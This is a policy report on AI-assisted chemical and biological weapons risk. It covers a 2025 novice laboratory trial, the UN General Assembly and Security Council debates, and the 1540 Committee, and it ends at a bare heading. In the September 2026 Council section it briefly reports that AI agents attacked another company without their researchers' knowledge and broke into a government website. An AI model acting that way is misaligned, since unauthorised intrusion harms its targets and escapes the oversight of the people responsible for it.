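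Biological AI tools have become more capable. Researchers recently used one to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. It was the first time generative AI had produced a genome-scale design. Many AI-generated designs still do not work. Chat interfaces now let people without specialist training operate some of these tools, but there is little research on how much this helps them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is an initial assessment of AI agents that use the tools on a person's behalf. It concludes that the agents' design abilities warrant targeted testing.

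Safeguards are harder to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) than when a company runs a chatbot on its own servers. The developer cannot take the weights back, and users can remove the protections. These models also help researchers design treatments, so restricting them would slow useful work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

When the second edition came out, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund a larger study of novices but had no results to report. Within weeks, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results of a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This was probably the same study, since the Forum was one of its funders. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls it one of the two most rigorous attempts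 yet to gather empirical evidence on this subject.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory biology experience, and 81% were undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

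Participants then worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The three middle tasks formed the "core sequence", a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants had goals but no instructions, could not ask other people for help, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

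| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

On the main measure, one more person succeeded in the internet group than in the AI group, but too few people succeeded overall to support a claim that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

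Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Chat transcripts show that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which helps explain why the benefit was uneven. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

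### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five in a statistical model. They used it to estimate how AI would affect success at a typical task of this kind. The central estimate is a 1.42-fold increase, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The upper end matches the one for the core sequence in the table, but the two numbers come from different calculations.)

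If 10 in 100 novices would succeed at a task using only the internet, the central estimate is that about 14 in 100 would succeed with AI, with an interval from about 7 to about 26. It is therefore possible that AI lowers the success rate, has no effect, or more than doubles it. The modelled probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%. A threefold improvement looks unlikely, and a tenfold one would be very hard to reconcile with these results.

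Those limits apply only to conditions like the trial's. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, and they worked in a laboratory already set up and stocked for them. They did not have to obtain materials, join the tasks into one continuous project, or turn a virus into a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. They also chose the combined analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned comparisons, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

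A ratio can also mislead when the starting chance is unknown. If a lone attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of success, multiplying it by 2.6 changes little. The same ratio matters more if the starting chance is one in a hundred, or if many people try. The trial provides a starting rate for its own tasks but not for an attack.

### The dispute over the size of the risk

Before the trial, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. It called for researchers to study the whole path to a harmful release, including access to materials, skills and facilities, instead of concentrating on models' knowledge. The trial supports part of this argument. Models' expert-level exam scores did not translate into success in the laboratory, where most participants failed at the core sequence with or without AI. But the trial's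 intervals are too wide for it to count as evidence that the fears are unfounded.

Computer-based studies point the other way. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley, gave novices complex biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI consistently beat those who had only internet search, and on several tests they beat trained experts. The two results are compatible because a model can do much of the work of producing a correct answer but cannot do the physical lab work. A novice may also not notice when the model's advice is wrong.

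Because of that second problem, novices may be the wrong people to study. AI might help experts more, since a trained biologist could spot a bad suggestion, ask a better question and use the rest of the advice. Experts are also closer to being able to make a weapon. But there are far more novices than experts, so even modest help to novices could enlarge the pool of possible attackers. A trial with novices cannot settle which group benefits most, and Bengio and colleagues report that specialists still disagree about it.

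The trial also used older models. Newer ones may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people are becoming more practised at using them, so a repeat of the trial today would likely find a larger effect. It is hard to judge from exam scores how much larger the effect would be, because the scores were already impressive in 2025, when the effect in the laboratory was modest.

The results justify government precautions against misuse, but they do not support claims that a chatbot has made biological weapons easy to build. The size of the risk remains very uncertain, and further laboratory trials with current models and more experienced participants would do the most to reduce that uncertainty.

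### How the weapons treaties appear in the report

The 2026 edition's section on biological and chemical risks mentions the BWC and the CWC once each, in the same sentence, and never mentions the OPCW. The main text of the October 2025 update mentions none of the three. These counts include full names and abbreviations in the text, boxes and captions, but exclude the reference lists.

The section names the chemical and biological weapons conventions only once, as an obstacle to research. Bengio and colleagues warn that people who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their results, might inadvertently violate national security laws or the two treaties. They repeat the warning when they discuss toxins designed with AI. The concern is understandable, but someone planning a trial would need to know where permitted protective research ends, and the section does not explain the general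 purpose criterion, which sets that limit.

The section also doesn't discuss what the treaties could contribute. It covers filters, DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines, but doesn't mention that the CWC has inspectors or that the BWC's members have been trying to agree on ways to check compliance. An AI policy official could read it all without learning that the conventions already prohibit the weapons it describes.

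The list of contributors may help explain this. None of the 2026 edition's writers lists a treaty body or disarmament office as an affiliation. The organisations that reviewed drafts include RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which both work on weapons policy, but no treaty secretariat. The government nominees listed on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page in July 2025 were mostly science advisers, academics and officials responsible for technology or industry, and none held a disarmament post. These affiliations show that governments and the chair did not turn to the OPCW or the BWC's secretariat, though some contributors may have worked on arms control in earlier jobs.

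## AI and weapons of mass destruction in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states can take part, discusses AI and weapons of mass destruction mostly separately. Since March 2024 it has adopted resolutions on AI for development, AI in armed forces and AI in nuclear command. None of these is about the danger of someone using an AI model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The UN Secretary-General covered that danger in a 2025 report, and a few delegations have raised it in debate.

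### How a draft becomes a resolution

The Assembly does most of its detailed work in six main committees, and every member state has a seat on each. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second Committee with economic and financial questions. In September 2025 the Assembly allotted 19 agenda items to the First Committee, according to the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025). The committee held a general debate, then debated particular kinds of weapons, and then voted on drafts.

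A draft usually goes through four steps:

1. One or more governments write it, submit it and look for co-sponsors.
2. The committee approves it, with or without a recorded vote. Delegations can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs.
3. The committee's rapporteur presents a report to the plenary (the full Assembly), which recommends that the Assembly adopt the draft.
4. The Assembly decides, usually in December, and the draft becomes a resolution.

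The same states vote in the First Committee and in the plenary, so the two results tend to be close. For example, Egypt's draft on a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East won 171 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, in committee (United Nations, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee*, 2025), and 173 to 3, with 3 abstentions, in the plenary (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

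Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. The Assembly can bind the UN itself, for example by setting its budget, but it cannot impose rules on governments as the Security Council did with Resolution 1540. In December 2025 the Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems, but this created no legal duty for any nuclear-armed state. A resolution against AI-assisted biological weapons would likewise not require governments to pass laws or companies to test models.

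The Assembly can, however, ask the Secretary-General to write a report, collect governments' views or call a meeting, and the next year's resolution can build on the result. Votes also show which governments support a principle and which are moving away from it.

A new subject has to compete with many others for the First Committee's attention. The committee adopted 63 drafts and decisions in 2025, only 14 of them without a vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on whole texts or parts of them. The United States told the committee to pass fewer resolutions and stop repeating unchanged ones every year. It introduced none of its own that autumn, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 4th plenary meeting* (2025).

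### Where AI goes and where the weapons go

The Assembly has dealt with civilian AI mainly in the plenary. Its first resolution on AI, adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024, concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. Wang (2026), in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, reports that it called for putting people first at every stage of AI, from design to use. That July, China proposed another resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and 140 states backed it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Both resolutions leave out military uses, as does the mandate of the scientific panel that the Assembly created in 2025.

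The Second Committee also discusses civilian AI as an economic development issue. At a meeting described in the United Nations' *Second Committee*, officials and delegates praised AI's potential to bring prosperity and called for urgent action on the widening digital gap between rich and poor countries.

The First Committee handles military AI and sorts its debates and drafts into clusters. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* (Acheson, 2025), a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes separate debates in October 2025 on nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and outer space. "Other weapons of mass destruction" mostly means chemical and biological ones. The committee voted on its 2024 draft on military AI under "other disarmament measures and international security", not under "other weapons of mass destruction". The same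 cluster included texts on women and disarmament, depleted uranium ammunition and disarmament education.

Each of these divisions is reasonable, but a chatbot that helps someone make a poison doesn't fit them well. Suppose a member of a terrorist group uses a commercial model to plan the production of a toxin. The Second Committee could discuss the model because it is a civilian product, but that committee deals with trade, finance and development. A resolution on AI in the military domain is also a poor fit because no army is involved. The toxin is a biological weapon under the BWC, which places the case in the cluster on other weapons of mass destruction, but delegations in that cluster have many other things to discuss, including recent allegations of chemical attacks.

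### AI in the military domain

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first resolution on military AI in 2024, with more than 60 co-sponsors. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution that December as resolution 79/239.

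The draft listed several dangers: an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and proliferation to non-state actors. Proliferation comes closest to the subject of chemical and biological misuse, but here it most naturally means armed groups acquiring military AI, such as drone software, rather than someone learning chemistry from a civilian model. The draft encouraged states to address the dangers and to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, which already have their own group of experts under a treaty on conventional weapons.

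In 2025 the Secretary-General delivered the report that followed from the first, non-binding resolution. That December the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the report's conclusions and on possible norms.

The 2025 resolution gained votes overall, but opposition also grew. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, and Israel voted against it, along with Russia, North Korea and Burundi. Neither the United States nor Israel had opposed the 2024 draft in committee or abstained on it. Russia's ambassador to the UN has said his country sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The same outlet reports that governments have postponed UN discussion of rules for AI-based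 weapons until 2028.

### The Secretary-General's report on science and technology

UN staff have gone further than the resolutions. In 2024 the First Committee approved, without a vote, a draft resolution on the role of science and technology in security and disarmament. The resulting Assembly resolution asked Secretary-General António Guterres for an updated survey of new technologies, as did the Pact for the Future, which world leaders had adopted that September. He published the survey in July 2025 as the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025). It covers technologies from drones to hypersonic missiles and has eight paragraphs on biology and chemistry.

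Guterres described several ways AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Biological design tools might enable people to develop agents that evade existing safeguards, particularly export controls. (Those controls often rely on lists of known agents, which might not include a newly designed one.) Language models and data-mining tools might help people obtain materials and information. AI might also reduce the training and skill that a weapons project needs. He said remotely operated laboratories make research cheaper and easier but could also lower the barriers to developing weapons.

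On chemistry, he wrote that language models were increasingly able to plan a synthesis, design experiments and connect these steps with automated equipment. These abilities could make it harder to prevent the development of chemical weapons, but they could also help inspectors, for example by improving chemical forensics, the study of samples for clues about where they came from.

The report's language is cautious throughout ("could", "may", "potentially"). This was fair given the evidence available in 2025, but some of the evidence Guterres cited was already old. For developers' "preliminary assessments" of the danger, he cited two studies from January 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI. His footnotes on biology and chemistry omit the first International AI Safety Report, which came out six months before his own report and covered the same questions in more depth.

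Guterres noted that AI safety institutes in some countries had assessed biological risks and concluded that UN members needed to pay more attention to them. But the only intergovernmental bodies he listed for biology and chemistry were those of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He pointed to the conventions' review conferences, held every five years, and to the BWC working group's attempt to set up a scientific advisory body. He did not mention in these paragraphs that ministers at the Seoul summit had agreed to work on thresholds for the same danger.

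### What delegations said

In October 2025, 65 delegations took part in the First Committee's debate on other weapons of mass destruction, up from 57 the year before. Fewer than 20 of them spoke at the closing meeting on 23 October, where two speakers, from Nepal and South Korea, mentioned AI by name. The United Nations' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025) provides an unofficial, machine-made transcript of that meeting.

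Nepal said it was concerned about "the potential misuse and integration of AI and dual-use technology" in weapons of mass destruction. It called for strong verification to prevent the misuse of dual-use products (those with both peaceful and hostile uses) and for help for the least developed countries, which often lack the money and expertise to enforce the treaties. South Korea warned in general terms that people might misuse emerging technologies, but it described AI as an opportunity, citing the American plan to use AI in enforcing the BWC.

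South Korea has now taken part in most of the relevant forums. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, raised AI at the OPCW and co-sponsored the resolution on military AI. Few governments are better placed to connect the work of these forums, yet its statement at this meeting did not mention the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons that ministers had agreed in Seoul.

Other delegations described the same worry without using the word AI. Algeria wanted action against non-state actors who use chemical weapons and misuse emerging technologies. Norway said the tools to engineer pathogens were becoming "more powerful, accessible, and harder to regulate". The most common practical request, supported by South Korea, India, Austria and the Philippines, was to set up a regular process for reviewing new science under the BWC. India also wanted governments to adapt the CWC's inspections to rapid scientific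 change.

These are sensible requests, and a scientific review body could examine AI. But nobody who spoke that morning asked for talks with AI companies, access to safety test results or contact with the AI summits. Even the OPCW's representative did not mention AI, and spent his few minutes on Syria, Ukraine and the four countries outside the CWC.

When people are already reporting injuries from chemical attacks, a delegate with a few minutes to speak may reasonably leave out a danger that researchers have not yet measured. Lithuania, speaking for about 50 countries, said Ukraine had recorded almost 11,000 cases in which Russian forces used munitions containing hazardous chemicals. Russia rejected accusations from Western countries and made its own about biological research near its borders. Iran and Israel each accused the other of grave violations. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee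 Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, found similar priorities in the debates on emerging technology, where most states pleaded for an end to wars fought with existing weapons.

Some governments are also wary of controls that might keep technology from them. China's *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) opened by pairing the elimination of biological and chemical weapons with the sharing of scientific benefits. Algeria, Cuba and Iran also defended access to biological and chemical technology. Any proposal to restrict biological AI tools would have to address this concern.

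AI came up again when the committee, now chaired by Nepal, met in October 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, listed AI among the new technologies that challenge international security, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi tăng cường đối thoại giải trừ quân bị*. Vietnam asked for multilateral dialogue on AI, and the Assembly's president wanted more discussion of AI and autonomous weapons. On 19 October, India told the committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

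India also spoke about chemical and biological weapons. It warned that terrorists might acquire weapons of mass destruction and urged vigilance over transfers of sensitive technology, according to The New Indian Express's *India urges global vigilance over transfer of sensitive weapons technology* (2026). It had made much the same appeal a year earlier. Such vigilance works less well for an AI model that anyone can download than for a shipment of laboratory equipment, which an official can stop at a border.

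### Russia's civilian AI text of November 2026

The next Assembly text on AI did not concern weapons, and it divided the membership far more than the military texts had. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft supporting the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters.

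According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the text opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing nations and explicitly excludes military applications. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions.

The opponents had more specific complaints, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarised. The United States said the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. Ireland, on behalf of the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Even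 Mexico, which voted in favour, insisted that states respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two AI bodies. (EconoTimes counts 47 abstentions. That is also its figure for a trade resolution the same committee approved, so it may be a slip.)

The draft goes to the plenary in December 2026. Whatever happens there, the vote shows that even a text that leaves out the most sensitive uses of AI has become hard to pass, whereas the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution by consensus in March 2024. Russia also takes different positions in the two committees. It wants the UN to have a central role in civilian AI but has voted against the UN's resolutions on military AI.

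The exclusion of military applications, like the limit in the Paris summit's statement, does not necessarily rule out discussion of terrorists misusing AI for chemical or biological weapons. But delegates in an economic committee have little reason to raise the subject, and a government that wanted to avoid it could easily argue that weapons belong in the First Committee.

### Whether any resolution covers AI help with chemical or biological weapons

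The table lists the main texts on AI and the resolutions on chemical and biological weapons most closely related to AI. Votes are in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Subject | Stage | Result | Relevance to AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Plenary | Consensus | Limited to civilian AI for development |
| July 2024 | AI capacity-building | Plenary | Adopted, with 140 backers | Limited to civilian AI for development |
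| Autumn 2024 | AI in the military domain | First Committee | 165–2–6 | Mentions proliferation to non-state actors |
| December 2024 | Strengthening the BWC | Plenary | No vote | Asks for views on a possible biosecurity agency |
| December 2024 | The CWC | Plenary | 161–9–15 | Mainly concerns past use and unfinished destruction |
| December 2025 | AI in the military domain | Plenary | 167–5–5 | Arranges talks in Geneva on military AI |
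| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Plenary | 118–9–44 | Limited to nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | New types of weapons of mass destruction | First Committee | 177 in favour | Concerns new kinds of weapon |
| November 2026 | Support for the UN's AI panel and dialogue | Second Committee | 79–57–42 | Excludes military applications |

None of these texts is about AI helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The Assembly adopts more than 60 First Committee texts a year, many of them long, so one of them could mention the subject in passing, but that would still fall short of the Seoul ministerial statement.

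The resolution on new types of weapons of mass destruction probably doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns weapons that would fall outside the existing classes. A poison designed with AI would still be a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

The 2024 resolution on the BWC is more promising. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' proposals for strengthening the convention, including their views on whether an international agency for biological safety and security would be feasible. A government could respond by proposing work on AI, though the Assembly did not specifically ask for this.

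India's resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists is another candidate for language on AI. India has introduced it since 2002, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted it without a vote, with around 90 sponsors and co-sponsors. It already concerns the same people as the Seoul paragraph. Adding a sentence about AI, or asking the Secretary-General to report on it, would not require a new committee or agenda item.

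India might still hesitate. Its resolution is valuable partly because nobody votes against it, and the United States and Russia have both opposed recent AI texts, though for different reasons. Adding a reference to AI could end that consensus and would produce only a non-binding recommendation. Governments that want firm rules may also prefer to work through the BWC, where members can adopt decisions about their own treaty. But the Assembly can commission a report by majority vote, which the deadlocked BWC meetings cannot do.

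## AI and mass-casualty weapons in the Security Council

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can order every government to act, as it did with Resolution 1540. It has held four high-level meetings on AI, in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. Speakers warned about WMD at each, but the Council has not adopted a resolution on the danger.

### What the Council can produce

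Fifteen states sit on the Council. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can act in several ways:

- **Resolution.** This needs nine votes and no veto. Its decisions are binding, although many resolutions also contain passages that only urge or encourage.
- **Presidential statement.** This sets out a view that all 15 members share. It does not bind anyone, and a single member can stop it.
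- **Subsidiary committee.** All 15 members also sit on committees that follow up particular resolutions. The committee on Resolution 1540 works by consensus.

The Council's AI meetings were thematic debates, which usually produce only a record of what people said. The Council's presidency changes every month, and each country that holds it can promote a subject of its own. South Korea, for example, planned its 2025 meeting on AI as the "signature event" of its presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The president circulates a note with questions, invited experts brief the members, and the members read prepared speeches. They have nothing to vote on unless they have negotiated a text beforehand.

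Members can also hold informal gatherings, called Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation. Greece, France and South Korea followed in April 2025 with one on trustworthy AI for peace and security.

### The British and American meetings

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres briefed the Council with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres said the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology was alarming. Clark warned that a system that helps people understand biology could also help them build biological weapons. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and said AI could help states and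 non-state actors pursue WMD, but could also help stop proliferation.

Other permanent members had different concerns. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments not to use it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI.

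Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting on 19 December 2024. The briefers were Guterres and two computer scientists, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) counts 19 speakers in a little over two hours. Guterres's main warning about WMD was that countries must not combine nuclear arms with AI.

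### South Korea's debate, September 2025

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the third meeting, on 24 September 2025. Guterres briefed the Council again, along with Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. The UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the meeting, shows that chemical and biological weapons took up very little of the debate. Guterres said AI must never "lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons". Bengio listed chemical and biological weapons among malicious uses of AI, along with cyberattacks and disinformation. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, warned that malign actors could gain access to "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons".

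No other Council member named either kind of weapon. Guyana included WMD in a list of dangers, and Pakistan and Sierra Leone raised the use of AI in nuclear forces. Lee described AI as a tool for monitoring proliferation. He also mentioned the Seoul summit's declaration, but not its ministerial statement on chemical and biological weapons.

The permanent members disagreed about whether the Council should have a role in AI. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role indispensable and asked it to promote a joint response to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies. He also said that ideological fixations, including "so-called existential risk", endangered progress. France wanted the Council to contribute in areas within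 its mandate, such as preventing conflict, and to stay consistent with work elsewhere in the UN.

Russia made the most detailed case against Council involvement. Its representative argued that a subject as broad as AI did not fit the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security. He also said Western states had too many of the 15 seats and might use them to impose rules that protected their lead in technology. He preferred forums open to all countries, such as the expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. He called it "at the very least premature" for the Council to discuss how AI affects non-proliferation.

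Russia's complaint about representation is serious, because 178 UN members have no seat on the Council and would still have to obey any binding decision. But none of the forums Russia suggested specialises in keeping chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, while the Council has had a committee for that since 2004.

In its note for the meeting, South Korea asked members how the Council could use its "tools and mandates" against the misuse of AI, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 1540 Committee was an obvious answer, yet none of the 15 members mentioned the committee, Resolution 1540 or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Slovenia came closest to proposing a follow-up when it asked for regular briefings from the Secretary-General on AI and security.

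### The company heads, September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it. The briefers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (a platform where people share AI models) and Bengio.

The organisers were mainly worried about AI systems that escape human control. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reports that a European diplomat said the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war. Recent events had made this more urgent. The Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) recalls that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without their researchers' knowledge, and that one had broken into an Australian government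 website.

Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI could endanger humanity, giving the development of biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced models as his two examples. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he called for agreements to ban the use of AI for biological weapons, for common testing standards and for international reporting of serious incidents. Amodei could draw on Anthropic's own tests, which his audience could not easily check. He also had a commercial interest in common standards, since they would apply to Anthropic's competitors too.

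Altman spoke more about who should decide. He said that the most important choices "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. Before the meeting, an OpenAI executive said Altman would urge leaders to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and for companies' safeguards.

Bengio's safety report makes no policy recommendations, but he urged governments to license frontier AI when he spoke to the Council, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as calling AI's dangers "real and imminent". He was speaking about AI in general. For biological weapons alone, "imminent" would go further than his report, published seven months earlier, which described the evidence that AI gives attackers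 practical help as mixed.

The governments' replies were mostly about regulation. Barrot wanted an international framework. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said countries could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China also accepts international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

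Kratsios refused, in almost the same terms as the year before. He said the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, the name President Trump had given AI in a speech the previous day. Kratsios accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). (Washington and Beijing discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents separately that week.)

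He gave two reasons. The first was sovereignty. He said Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he pointed out that the US government already worked with frontier developers to test new models. The second reason, which 444 reported, was that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology that nobody fully understands.

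The second argument has some force against detailed rules on how companies build models, since those rules could quickly become outdated. It is much weaker against action on terrorists' weapons. A government can punish someone for making a toxin without understanding how the chatbot that helped them works. Council action is also more compatible with sovereignty than it first appears, because Resolution 1540 leaves each country to write and enforce its own laws.

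| Meeting | Chair | Briefers | Main warnings about WMD | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Guterres, Clark, Zeng | Biological weapons (Clark); WMD in the hands of states and others (Britain) | None |
| December 2024 | United States | Guterres, LeCun, Li | AI combined with nuclear weapons (Guterres) | None |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres, Bengio, Choi | Chemical and biological weapons (Bengio, Britain); nuclear decisions (Guterres) | None |
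| September 2026 | France | Altman, Amodei, Delangue, Bengio | Biological weapons (Amodei) | None reported |

### The committee on Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 doesn't mention AI, but the ban on weapons of mass destruction it requires in national law applies whatever tools someone uses. So without creating new duties, the 1540 Committee could ask governments whether their laws and export controls cover AI models that help with such weapons, and share examples from countries that have dealt with the problem.

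The committee has shown no sign of doing this. The UN's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026) includes a machine-made transcript of the Council's 16 March 2026 briefing on the committee's work. The American representative, who held the Council's presidency that month, reported that the committee had taken part in 26 outreach events in 2025 and published its first voluntary guide, on export controls. She said 157 countries now had a designated official for the resolution, but she did not mention AI.

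China was the only member to name AI as a proliferation risk. It listed AI with 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology, and asked all countries to strengthen oversight so that non-state actors could not misuse these technologies for proliferation. Britain, Colombia, Latvia, Pakistan and Panama made a similar point about new technology in general. Britain said the rapid spread of such technology had made the threat "more acute, not less".

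Russia did not want the committee to take up the subject. Its representative said members must not bring in topics that went beyond Resolution 1540, such as "the development of new technologies", counter-terrorism and sanctions. He also objected to giving the committee any oversight function.

One practical argument for a narrow agenda is that many governments are still putting basic controls in place and need the committee's help. Liberia, for instance, welcomed assistance with better detection equipment at its international airport and main port. The committee's small staff would have less time for requests like this if it spent time on language models.

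The legal case is weaker. Resolution 2325, which the Council, including Russia, adopted unanimously in 2016, asked the committee to take note of how non-state actors might use rapid advances in science and technology for proliferation. Asking how governments handle AI-assisted weapons seems to fall within that request, although a general discussion of AI would not.

The committee also had no chair in March 2026, because Council members had not agreed on who would lead their committees that year. Panama, which chaired it in 2025, expressed regret that it could not fully begin its work until May of that year. Three of the nine posts in its group of experts were vacant. Britain complained that "unwarranted objections" kept the remaining experts from attending outreach events, but did not name the country that had objected. Russia said the experts answered only to the committee and could not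 act on their own.

This matters for AI because the experts do most of the technical work. They check what each country has reported and help governments draft laws. A government would naturally ask them for advice on export controls for biological design tools, but they would need the committee's consent to run or attend a workshop on the subject.

### Why a shared fear produces no text

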